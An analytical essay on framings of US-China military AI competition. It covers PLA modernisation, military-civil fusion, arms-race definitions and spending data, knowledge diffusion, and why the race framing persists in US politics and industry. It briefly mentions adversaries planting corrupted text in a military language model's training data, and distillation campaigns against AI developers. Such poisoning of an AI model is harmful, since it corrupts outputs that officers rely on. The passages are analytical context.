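# Framings of US-China military AI competition and their analytical alternatives

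## The Chinese military's AI programme and the words used to describe it

China and the United States are both building artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, from repair-scheduling software to weapons that can find a target without a human operator. Much English-language writing about China's effort treats it as a race and focuses on who is ahead. Other analysts start from how armed forces adopt new technology, the military problems Chinese commanders want solved, or the dangers both countries face. To follow their disagreement, a reader needs to know what the Chinese military is, what it means by its AI terms, and how loosely outsiders use the term "military AI".

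### The PLA and its three stages of modernization

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belongs to the Chinese Communist Party. Its members "formally and explicitly serve the Party, not the country", according to the US Congressional Research Service (CRS) in its *China Primer* (2026) on the political system. The PLA dates from 1927 and won the civil war for the Party in 1949. A companion CRS primer lists four services (army, navy, air force and rocket force) and four arms, including a Cyberspace Force. An older edition, the CRS *China Primer* (2021), put the PLA's strength at two million.

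The Party directs the PLA through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs while also leading the Party and the state. *Overtaking on the Curve?* (Lee, 2023) explains that the commission appoints senior officers directly and that political commissars extend Party control through the ranks. As a result, Lee argues, the PLA's use of AI follows, at least nominally, the Party's priorities and above all the views of its top leader.

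The commission has shrunk from seven members to two. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported in August that two more members had been removed after investigations into suspected violations of discipline and law. That left Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, who also holds a post in the military's internal discipline body, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). In *Peace Disease*, a study for a Washington think tank, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) expect the purges to hurt the PLA in combat. They also think pairing a commander with a commissar risks confusion in battle.

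Chinese planners divide the PLA's modernization into three stages. Mechanization equips the PLA, which once relied on masses of infantry, with ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. This stage produced the Fujian, China's third aircraft carrier, which the navy commissioned in November 2025 (Chomsky, *U.S. Department of War report outlines Chinese military growth and security risks*). Informatization gives the forces networks, information systems and data, so that a radar or a satellite can pass what it detects to a distant command post. Intelligentization adds AI and related technologies to weapons, command and support.

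A 2018 Chinese assessment, discussed in Lee's study, found that the PLA's surveillance systems were already collecting a great deal of information but that the force lacked AI tools to process it. The sensors and data links belong to the second stage, informatization, while the missing software belongs to the third, intelligentization. By 2026 the PLA was looking for roughly this kind of software. Two US House committees cited procurement records in which it sought servers able to run the Chinese language models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

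The stages overlap. An aircraft carrier, for example, is a machine full of radars and data links. Lee reads the Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper as describing a PLA that was still finishing mechanization while it worked on informatization and prepared for the next stage. The official goal for 2027 is to "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", as quoted in the Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, stresses that informatization and intelligentization are meant to advance in parallel. The later goals are to "basically" complete modernization by 2035 and to have "world-class forces" by 2049.

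The overlap also makes the PLA's AI dependent on the network that supplies its data. The PLA's core operational concept, which the Department of War translates as Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, calls for a single network of sensors and command systems, with AI sorting the data quickly enough for commanders to find weak points in the US force and strike them. If the network is patchy, AI at the command post has little data to sort. Judging the military significance of a Chinese advance in AI therefore also requires knowing the state of the systems that would feed the AI and act on its output.

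### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies, universities and technology into defence work. The Party's leadership renewed it in July 2024 with a resolution to reform the science, technology and industrial sectors that serve defence, though the Department of War notes that the resolution gave neither details nor a timetable. AI is only one part of the effort. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, judges that China is probably improving its general ability to mobilise civilian resources for military purposes.

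The policy makes obvious sense in AI because, Lee finds, the civilian sector leads the country's development of the technology. The PLA publishes requests for proposals, which describe what it wants and invite bids. Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, have studied these requests and think their unusual frankness is probably meant to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry. Contact can also be more direct. The House committees reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI developer, several times, most recently in August 2026. What the visitors discussed is unknown.

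A visit to Zhipu and an order for servers are evidence that the PLA is interested in civilian AI and has access to it. They do not show whether the PLA has a command system that works, or whether officers have trained on it and trust it. If the PLA can call on any company, then any new model from that company is a potential military asset, and American officials would be careless to ignore it. But this reasoning can easily lead to counting every advance in Chinese civilian AI as an advance in Chinese military power, which the evidence does not establish.

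In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers had used models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence purposes. If every DeepSeek release counts as a gain for the PLA, then by the same reasoning some of OpenAI's releases should count too. Military-civil fusion is a good reason to watch civilian AI in China, but a poor reason to use it as a measure of the PLA.

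### What "military AI" covers

The term "military AI" covers both a program that predicts when an engine part will fail and a swarm of armed drones. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a term this broad does more harm than good. They support this by examining how each kind of system goes wrong.

Maintenance software learns from sensor readings and repair logs. It learns mainly from aircraft that return, so it has little data on the worst accidents, in which the records are often lost with the aircraft. For image recognition in weapons, the concern is the amount of training data. The makers of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertise an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues point out that this is 556 minutes of footage at the speed of cinema film, and they doubt that less than ten hours is enough for a weapon meant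 to destroy vehicles and the people in them.

Decision support systems gather and analyse information and suggest options to a commander. Lavender, an Israeli system, for example, scores individuals on evidence such as phone records and changes of address, then ranks them as possible targets. Part of the risk is that an officer may formally make every decision and still come to accept the ranking without much thought. Drone swarms raise concerns about how an armed drone behaves once it loses contact with the others, and about whether humans can follow the swarm's "reasoning" during or after a mission. Militaries also use language models to search regulations and draft routine documents. Even in this work, a model that swaps a legal term for a near-synonym can change what an order permits, and an adversary can plant corrupted text in the model's training data.

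These faults need different remedies. More footage might improve the missile, but it would not help the officer who defers to a ranking. Wood and colleagues therefore want researchers and officials to name the system and its use, and to drop "AI" where they can. They borrow a comparison from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine because it enables many other technologies. On this view, "China is ahead in military AI" means little until the speaker adds a use, such as "in detecting submarines" or "in forecasting demand for spare parts". The PLA's own requests range just as widely, from decision support to recognising people by their gait.

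Wood and colleagues concede, however, that many real systems combine several sorts of AI, and they deliberately leave most questions about the context of use for other work. General-purpose language models are also hard to fit into their approach. According to the House committees, the PLA has used or explored such models for cyber drills, medical records and software development on isolated internal networks. One better model could improve all of these at once, and a general comparison of Chinese and American models would then provide some military information. It would be less informative about a missile seeker or a maintenance program, which depend on their own specialised data.

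As of late 2026, that general comparison favours the United States. The strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the American leaders by some months. By itself, this gap is weak evidence about the systems either military has fielded. A months-old model may be good enough to write summaries for a staff officer, and a unit without a secure network cannot use even the newest one. Jones and colleagues point out more broadly that technology does not translate directly into military effectiveness. The PLA weaknesses they list include falsified training certificates and difficulty striking targets that planners did not pick in advance, neither of which would appear in a comparison of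 models.

### What a framing does

The comparison of models nonetheless gets most of the attention, partly because of the language of racing. The headline of Euronews' *'AI is the key to global power status'* (June 2026) refers to China's "race to militarise artificial intelligence". DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), which covers the Pentagon's 2025 assessment, describes China as "catching up" in a race for generative AI. Both phrases are framings, which are ways of describing a subject that settle, usually without argument, which question to ask about it, which evidence counts as an answer, and what sort of remedy would make sense.

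Suppose, for example, that Chinese state television reports that a PLA unit on the coast facing Taiwan has tested a swarm of sixty drones. The drones divided a stretch of hills among themselves, kept searching after a jammer cut their radio link, and found a dummy missile launcher under camouflage netting.

A reader who treats the item as a race result will ask whether the United States can do the same. The relevant evidence is then whatever allows a comparison, such as the number of drones, the date of the nearest American equivalent and the chips on board. If China seems to be ahead, the natural response is to spend more, move faster or cut off its supply of chips.

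An analyst of adoption, the process by which a military turns an available technology into routine capability, would ask whether an ordinary unit or the manufacturer's engineers flew the drones, and whether the operators knew where the launcher was. The number sixty would matter little. The analyst would also look for a training course, a stock of spare parts and a second unit with the same equipment. Until those appear, it is sensible to withhold judgement on the PLA, and perhaps to ask whether American units could get a promising prototype through their own procurement system any sooner.

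A third reader focuses on the launcher. Mobile missiles hidden in hills are a problem for any force attempting a landing, and a defender would use jamming to protect them. On this reading, the test is an attempt to solve a particular military problem, and the relevant evidence is how well the drones work in rain, in forest and against decoys. Taiwan's response could be similarly narrow. It could buy more dummy launchers, move the real ones more often or find a way to disrupt the swarm that does not rely on cutting its radio link.

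Someone worried about shared dangers would focus on the failure of the link, after which no human could call the drones off. If they had been carrying explosives during a crisis, a mistaken identification could have started a fight that neither government wanted. This reader would ask what the drones do by default when they lose contact, and whether an opposing commander could tell a search from an attack. The same questions apply to American swarms, so the remedy involves both countries. They could hold talks, set common testing standards, or agree that armed drones must turn back when the link drops.

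All four readings can be correct at once, since each describes something that happened in the hills, but they would lead to different reactions if the facts changed. If the television crew had staged the whole search, the analyst of adoption would lose interest, while a reader tracking who is ahead might already have recorded a Chinese lead. If the swarm had mistaken a farm truck for the launcher, the reader tracking who is ahead would record a Chinese failure and feel some relief, while the reader concerned with shared dangers would have more reason to worry.

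## Does the competition meet the definition of a race or an arms race?

Anyone who says that China or the United States is ahead assumes that the two countries are competing over one thing and that being ahead in it matters. Calling the competition a race also implies that there is a finish line and that the leader keeps the advantage long enough to benefit from it. Calling it an arms race adds the claim that each side spends because the other does. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. The United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear arsenals against each other for decades without a finish line, and a country can hold a long lead in a technology that its rival has hardly tried to develop.

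The claim about spending is the easiest to test, because scholars of arms races have attached numbers to it.

### Wallace's definition

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must come from the rivalry and not from domestic causes. The rivals must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, which can reach 20 or 25. Other scholars set different thresholds and some set none, but rapid growth above the normal level is a common criterion. Under this definition, a state that modernizes its forces, even with one rival in mind, is not in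 an arms race unless its spending grows abnormally fast.

Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about capabilities and interdependence, but argues that military spending on AI is nowhere near high enough for an arms race. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Adding private investment would raise the figure but further weaken the case for calling the competition an arms race, since most of that money does not go into weapons.

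Wallace's test concerns growth, whereas $5 billion is a level of spending, and a small programme can double every year. But the figure does show that AI was not pushing the whole defence budget into abnormal growth, since doubling the Pentagon's AI research in a single year would have raised total spending by 0.7 percent. That calculation held for 2020, but it looks different with the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027).

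### The test with newer figures

Total military spending still supports Scharre's conclusion that the competition is not an arms race. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), Chinese military spending rose by 7.4 percent in real terms in 2025, to an estimated $336 billion, while American spending fell by 7.5 percent, to $954 billion. Between 2016 and 2025, Chinese spending grew by 62 percent and American spending by 11 percent, or about 5.5 and 1.2 percent a year. China's rate is somewhat above Wallace's normal range but well below the 10 percent threshold, and the American rate is below the normal range. Scharre also says that militaries take a growing share of national wealth in an arms race, but the American share fell from 3.4 to 3.1 percent of GDP over the period, and China's began and ended at 1.7 percent. Countries can exceed Wallace's threshold,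 as Germany and Taiwan did in 2025, when their spending rose by 24 and 14 percent.

SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, and American military spending fell in 2025 because Congress approved no new supplemental money for Ukraine through the Pentagon. The fall therefore had little to do with China. SIPRI's Nan Tian expects it to be short-lived, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, because Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026.

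The request for 2027 is much larger again. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put it at $1.5 trillion, 42 percent above the current year. If Congress agreed, American spending would be growing at an arms-race rate even after inflation. But $350 billion of that is "mandatory" money outside the regular annual budget, and the administration was counting on reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. By late November 2026 Congress had run out of time for that, according to Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee (quoted in Beinart, *Coons*, Defense Daily, 2026). Coons expected a final figure nearer $1 trillion, which would mean almost no growth, since a 42 percent rise to $1.5 trillion implies a current budget of a little over $1 trillion.

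The budget lines for AI and autonomy grow far faster. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and other uncrewed systems and had $225.9 million the year before. Its total request for drones and defences against them was more than $74 billion, triple the 2026 level, according to ExecutiveGov. It also asked for $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", mostly government-owned computing centres. That programme had no funding in the two previous years, according to the news site Defence Blog, which cited the procurement section of the request.

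| Measure | Change on previous year | Under Wallace's thresholds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, total spending, 2025 | +7.4% (real, estimated) | Above normal, below an arms race | SIPRI |
| United States, total spending, 2025 | −7.5% (real) | Below normal | SIPRI |
| United States, total request for 2027 | +42% | Arms race | Bloomberg Government |
| United States, total for 2027 if Congress settles near $1 trillion | Roughly flat | Below normal | Calculated from Bloomberg Government and Beinart |
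| United States, drones and counter-drone systems, 2027 request | About +200% | Far above | ExecutiveGov |
| United States, autonomous warfare group, 2027 request | About +24,000% | Far above | Calculated from Bloomberg Government |
| United States, sovereign AI infrastructure, 2027 request | From zero | No rate exists | Defence Blog |
| China, military AI | Unpublished | Unknown | None |

*The American budget figures for 2027 do not allow for inflation.*

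Wallace wrote the thresholds for whole military budgets, so they fit a single budget line poorly. The 24,000 percent increase mainly reflects how little the office had before. A fairer test is how much AI adds to growth in the total budget. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy together. Against a current budget of a little over $1 trillion, these programmes alone would add nearly ten percentage points of growth, just short of Wallace's arms-race threshold if everything else stayed constant. Judging by the request, AI spending is now large enough to matter to the total. Scharre had dismissed the arms race because that spending was too small.

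However, the request overstates the case. The department describes its drone money as a "multi-year investment", and MeriTalk reports the same of the money for AI infrastructure, so spending in any one year would be lower. The label also covers a wide range of spending. Of the $53.6 billion in mandatory money for drones, $13.5 billion would go to a logistics network, including leased sites and container platforms, and $14.4 billion to defending against drones. The software that lets autonomous systems work together would get $4.5 billion.

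Comparison with earlier years is no easier. The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own category in the 2026 request, at $13.4 billion, of which $9.4 billion was for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, showed that the money was spread across 348 budget lines. Without the counter-drone money, the new $53.6 billion falls to $39.2 billion, nearly three times the 2026 figure. Spread over three years, that $39.2 billion is about $13 billion a year, which is no growth from 2026, although the new request has roughly $20 billion more for drones and counter-drone work elsewhere.

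Congress may settle much of this by declining to provide the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill, summarised in *Defense, 2027*, would move nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into the regular budget and give the autonomous warfare group an additional $3 billion. That is still more than thirteen times what the group had. By that measure the United States is arming very fast, but the additional money is only about 0.3 percent of total defence spending.

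The calculation cannot be made for China, because its official budget announcement gives a total and a growth rate but no figure for AI or autonomy. China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* puts the budget at 1.91 trillion yuan, up 7 percent, the eleventh consecutive year of single-digit growth. Even the total is uncertain, because SIPRI's estimate for 2025 is about 30 percent above the official 1.78 trillion yuan that China Daily reports, at the exchange rate the newspaper used for 2026. When a civilian company pays to develop a model that the PLA later adopts, the development cost may not appear in the defence budget either. Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides at once, and for AI the public evidence covers only the American side.

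An arms race also requires that the rivalry cause the growth in military spending. A PLA spokesperson told reporters that Beijing coordinates defence spending with economic growth, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), and defence spending's steady 1.7 percent share of GDP is consistent with that. The steady share is weak evidence, because a government could hold it constant while still responding to Washington, and because this year's 7 percent increase in defence spending exceeds the economic growth target of 4.5 to 5 percent that Fatimah (2026) reported in *China sets lower growth target as domestic consumption lags*.

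American motives are just as mixed. Of the $350 billion in mandatory money, $113 billion was for the defence industrial base, partly to bring industries back to the United States, and $36 billion was for barracks, family housing and school vouchers. The Department of War justifies its drone purchases by citing lessons from recent conflicts, and its computing centres by citing the waste of buying chips piecemeal. It openly cites the need to stay ahead of adversaries only for a $500 million item for AI "pace setting projects". China surely influences the larger sums too, but the documents do not show by how much.

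### Whether there is a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) criticise the White House's AI Action Plan for comparing AI to the space race. The space race had a recognisable end, when American astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, but Arbel and Tokson argue that military AI competition has none, because each country keeps accumulating capabilities and the other keeps responding. In their view, a country could win lastingly only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. They think officials should say so if that is what they mean by winning.

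Pascal and Hwang (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* that it is unclear what winning in AI would consist of, because machine learning is a set of tools with uses ranging from recognising objects in images to composing symphonies. The PLA does have target years (2027, 2035 and 2049), but these are deadlines that China can meet without preventing the United States from meeting its own.

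This objection is right about peacetime but less convincing about war. Once a conflict over Taiwan began, further progress would come too late for the opening battles, so even a one-year lead could matter a great deal if the fighting fell within that year. Arbel and Tokson accept that military research can bring a temporary battlefield advantage, but they attach little value to it because the competition continues afterwards. That doesn't help a side that has to fight while it is behind. But since nobody knows the date of a war in advance, this is an argument for constant readiness, which a sprint is a poor way to achieve.

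James Lewis, in an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, doubts that observers can tell who is ahead in AI, as they normally can in a race. In earlier arms races they could count battleships, missiles or bombs, though the totals were a poor guide to how well anyone would use them. For AI they might count deployed military systems, research spending, manufacturing capacity or business adoption, but there is no agreement on which of these matters for strategic advantage. Lewis writes that an "artful selection" of statistics can support any story. His own reading favours the United States. He credits it with twice as many private-sector AI researchers as China and almost three times the investment, but notes that some studies suggest China leads in start-up investment.

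On Lewis's argument, a country can lead in particular uses of AI, but its leads can't be added into a single national score. This is a concern because, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, when neither side can measure the other's strength, both may go to war expecting to win.

### Whether a lead lasts

Arbel and Tokson's second argument is that AI knowledge spreads among competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released openly, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques. Knowledge can also spread less voluntarily through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic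 has documented distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax that involved more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that extra computation at this stage would give models new abilities, but they did not know whether the approach would work at scale. Although OpenAI revealed little about its methods, the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and they redirected their work towards it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which successfully used the same approach.

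Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who accelerates may speed up its followers too. They add that o1 changed the basis of the competition as well as the size of the gap. Much of the American lead had rested on chips, data and the money to train very large models. Once better reasoning methods mattered more, Chinese laboratories could compete on ideas.

The example shows that the success of a secret method can reveal the most valuable fact about it, that it works, but not that a lead is worthless. A follower who is always four months behind is still behind, and the value of those four months depends on how fast the technology is moving.

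Arbel and Tokson also name two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades: stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. Success in both depends on industrial capacity, enormous investment and manufacturing knowledge that people learn on the job and cannot easily write down. AI advances, by contrast, spread through published papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers.

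Military AI falls somewhere between the two. A reasoning technique can spread between the United States and China in four months. A navy's sonar recordings, its test results and the habits of a crew that has used a system for years are much harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson's evidence comes almost entirely from commercial language models, so it supports conclusions about those models better than conclusions about weapons. Lithography is also more than an exception to their rule, because AI runs on the chips it produces. If hardware is the limit on progress, a durable lead in making it could sustain a lead in AI. They come close to conceding this when they write that policymakers may correctly see chips, data centres and power generation as the way to a sustainable advantage.

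### The case for the race framing

The framing can be seriously defended without the finish line or the accounting definition. The rivalry is real, and even Lewis, who wants to retire the phrase "arms race", accepts that China and the United States are competing and that neither is willing to compromise. Scharre thinks that countries may well be in a race to adopt AI across their economies, and offers the industrial revolution as a precedent. Industrialization had no finish line, but countries were much better off doing it early. Between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia, which industrialized late, managed an increase of 7 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land surface.

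Someone can accept that there is a race and still favor restraint. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among companies and one between the superpowers, and concludes that Washington and Beijing should negotiate AI arms control. He uses the word "race" as a warning, and in his view dropping it would make the danger harder to see.

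The most ambitious defence holds that a lead in AI could compound. If AI systems speed up AI research, they will produce better systems that speed it up further. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, take this possibility seriously. Such an "intelligence explosion" might produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, so quickly that one state gained a decisive advantage, which would give the race something very like a finish line. Some analysts fear that a superintelligent system could find an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would undermine the opponent's nuclear deterrent.

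Arbel and Tokson reply that a lasting advantage would require exponential growth, whereas technologies normally show diminishing returns. Leaks of knowledge can keep the follower's delay short, but the leader's advantage also depends on the rate of progress. Suppose that two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. If progress slows until doubling takes two years, the leader is only about 19 percent more capable. If it speeds up until doubling takes three months, the leader is four times as capable.

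As evidence of diminishing returns, Arbel and Tokson cite scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Each further step in performance requires multiplying the computing power again. But those laws describe what happens when developers enlarge a model without changing its basic method, and researchers, human or artificial, also look for better methods. The o1 model, which Arbel and Tokson use as an example, was an advance in method.

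The pace of AI progress in 2026 does not support them either. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. It has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and its agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If returns to AI research are diminishing, they have not diminished enough to visibly slow progress.

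Fast progress still does not prove that gains are compounding, since the companies have also been spending far more on computing power, and rising investment can mask falling returns. The gap between leader and follower is a better test. If AI-assisted research were compounding for American laboratories alone, Chinese models should be falling further behind. The best open Chinese models are still only some months behind, which fits Arbel and Tokson's expectation that followers keep up. This evidence is not decisive, because unreleased American models may be further ahead and a delay of some months matters more when progress is this fast. Arbel and Tokson's conclusion that a lead is hard to keep has held up better in 2026 than their premise about returns. Their other reply, that the eventual limits will be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, is stronger, although it raises the problem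 of lithography again.

A compounding lead in research would also have to become a military lead. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of racing, wanted the United States to build superintelligence first and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues note that for this plan to work, China would have to refrain from attacking while it fell behind, and then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation without inflicting more damage than Americans could bear. They also see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. The argument that a research lead would compound may prove correct, but for now it describes a race that the United States could enter, perhaps as the only competitor.

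Scharre concedes that the framing has more support when applied to speed in battle. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States would do if its competitors let machines make decisions while Americans used machines only as assistants, and the machines proved faster even when they chose badly. Militaries already automate some defences against incoming rockets and missiles because people cannot react in time. If one side extends this automation to more of the battlefield, the other may feel it has to follow. Scharre calls this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure.

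The competition does not meet Wallace's definition, but Scharre suggests that it may fit the one biologists use. In biology, an arms race occurs when two species, or rivals within one species, keep adapting to each other, as when a predator's better eyesight favours prey with better camouflage. This definition does not depend on total spending. The race has no finish line, and neither side is necessarily better off after many rounds. An "arms race in speed" between two militaries could take the same form. Both would automate more and more decisions to keep pace, and both could end up with less control over their forces and no relative advantage.

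Scharre uses high-frequency trading as an example from outside warfare. Automated trades that take milliseconds have contributed to sudden market crashes, and financial regulators responded with circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too fast. No regulator has authority over the United States and China, so the two governments would have to create any equivalent for their armed forces themselves.

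## Why the race framing persists in American politics, industry and research

Pascal and Hwang objected to the phrase "arms race" in 2019, as did Scharre in 2021. Chatham House (2023) listed the idea that AI development is "a race" among the dominant assumptions in AI policy, and said that many of these assumptions misrepresent the evidence. In July 2025 the White House titled its AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and the plan's opening line describes a race "to achieve global dominance in AI".

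Critics questioned the race framing's accuracy, but many of the reasons it persists have little to do with accuracy. Companies use it to seek contracts and resist regulation. Officials use it because it is one of the few arguments about technology that both parties accept. Analysts cannot see most fielded military systems, so they count what is public, and those counts are easy to turn into rankings.

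### Companies and the China argument

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the US Senate about how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of users. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked what sort of regulation would not help, Zuckerberg gave the example of a crackdown on facial recognition. He accepted that companies should get special consent to use it, but said that American firms needed room to innovate or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors", as VentureBeat reported.

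That answer is an early case in *When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu presents much of its material in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which compares, case by case, what executives said about China with what their companies wanted at the time. Liu's account begins in 2017, when, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public funding to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

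Defence contractors used the comparison to ask for a larger military role for AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and likened AI's impact to that of nuclear weapons, according to AFCEA's *AI* and Transformer. Lewis's investment figures suggest the opposite, though Lewis and Wang may well be counting different kinds of spending. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

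The same argument then became a regular objection to regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to safety-test powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every proposal to it, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety oversight to get ahead of its rival.

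By then, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had also launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Zuckerberg was still making the race argument in August 2026, when he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

This is strong evidence that companies use the argument, but much weaker evidence that it works. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that the bill sorted models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned of losing to China, and the House passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Scale got its deal the year before Wang testified, and Palantir's $10 billion is the most the government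 may spend. Showing an effect would require comparing these requests with similar ones that never mentioned China, which Liu's article does not do.

The companies also disagree about what beating China requires. Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. Nvidia, which designs the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia's Jensen Huang persuaded President Trump to let the company sell its H20 chip to China again, arguing that the United States gains if China depends on American designs. Both positions suit the companies' commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

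Liu acknowledges that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which funded CSET and RAND when it was called Open Philanthropy. Both are among the think tanks that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's chip policy.

### Budgets and both parties

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu that the working rule in Washington is "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, is the best-documented link between the industry's version of the argument and the government's. Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that Schmidt was already on a Pentagon advisory board in late 2017, when he began to warn forcefully that China was overtaking the United States. By Siegel's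 account, Schmidt in effect proposed the National Security Commission on AI, which he then chaired.

The commission's final report, in 2021, called for closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, well short of fivefold, and the technology improved so much in those years that spending would have risen anyway. The much larger request for 2027 is even harder to attribute to the race framing, because the Pentagon mostly gave other reasons for it in the request documents.

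The evidence for bipartisan support is better. Axios reported in January 2025 that President Biden's senior officials had weighed every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, to which both parties appoint members, had just recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

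The Biden and Trump administrations drew almost opposite policies from the race framing. Several of Biden's officials thought that AGI might arrive soon and that whoever built it first would keep a decisive advantage, so they tried to keep chips from Chinese laboratories. Several of Trump's key advisers doubt that AGI is close. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, selling chips abroad helps the US win. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

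The Action Plan is just as flexible about the role of government. It calls for removing regulatory barriers and discourages states from passing their own AI laws, but it also calls for faster infrastructure projects and more government purchasing, especially by the Department of Defense. CERRE (2026), a European think tank on regulation, concludes that the plan asserts state influence over the whole AI industry, primarily in the name of the race, and so brings American policy closer to China's. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes a shift from deregulation to industrial policy.

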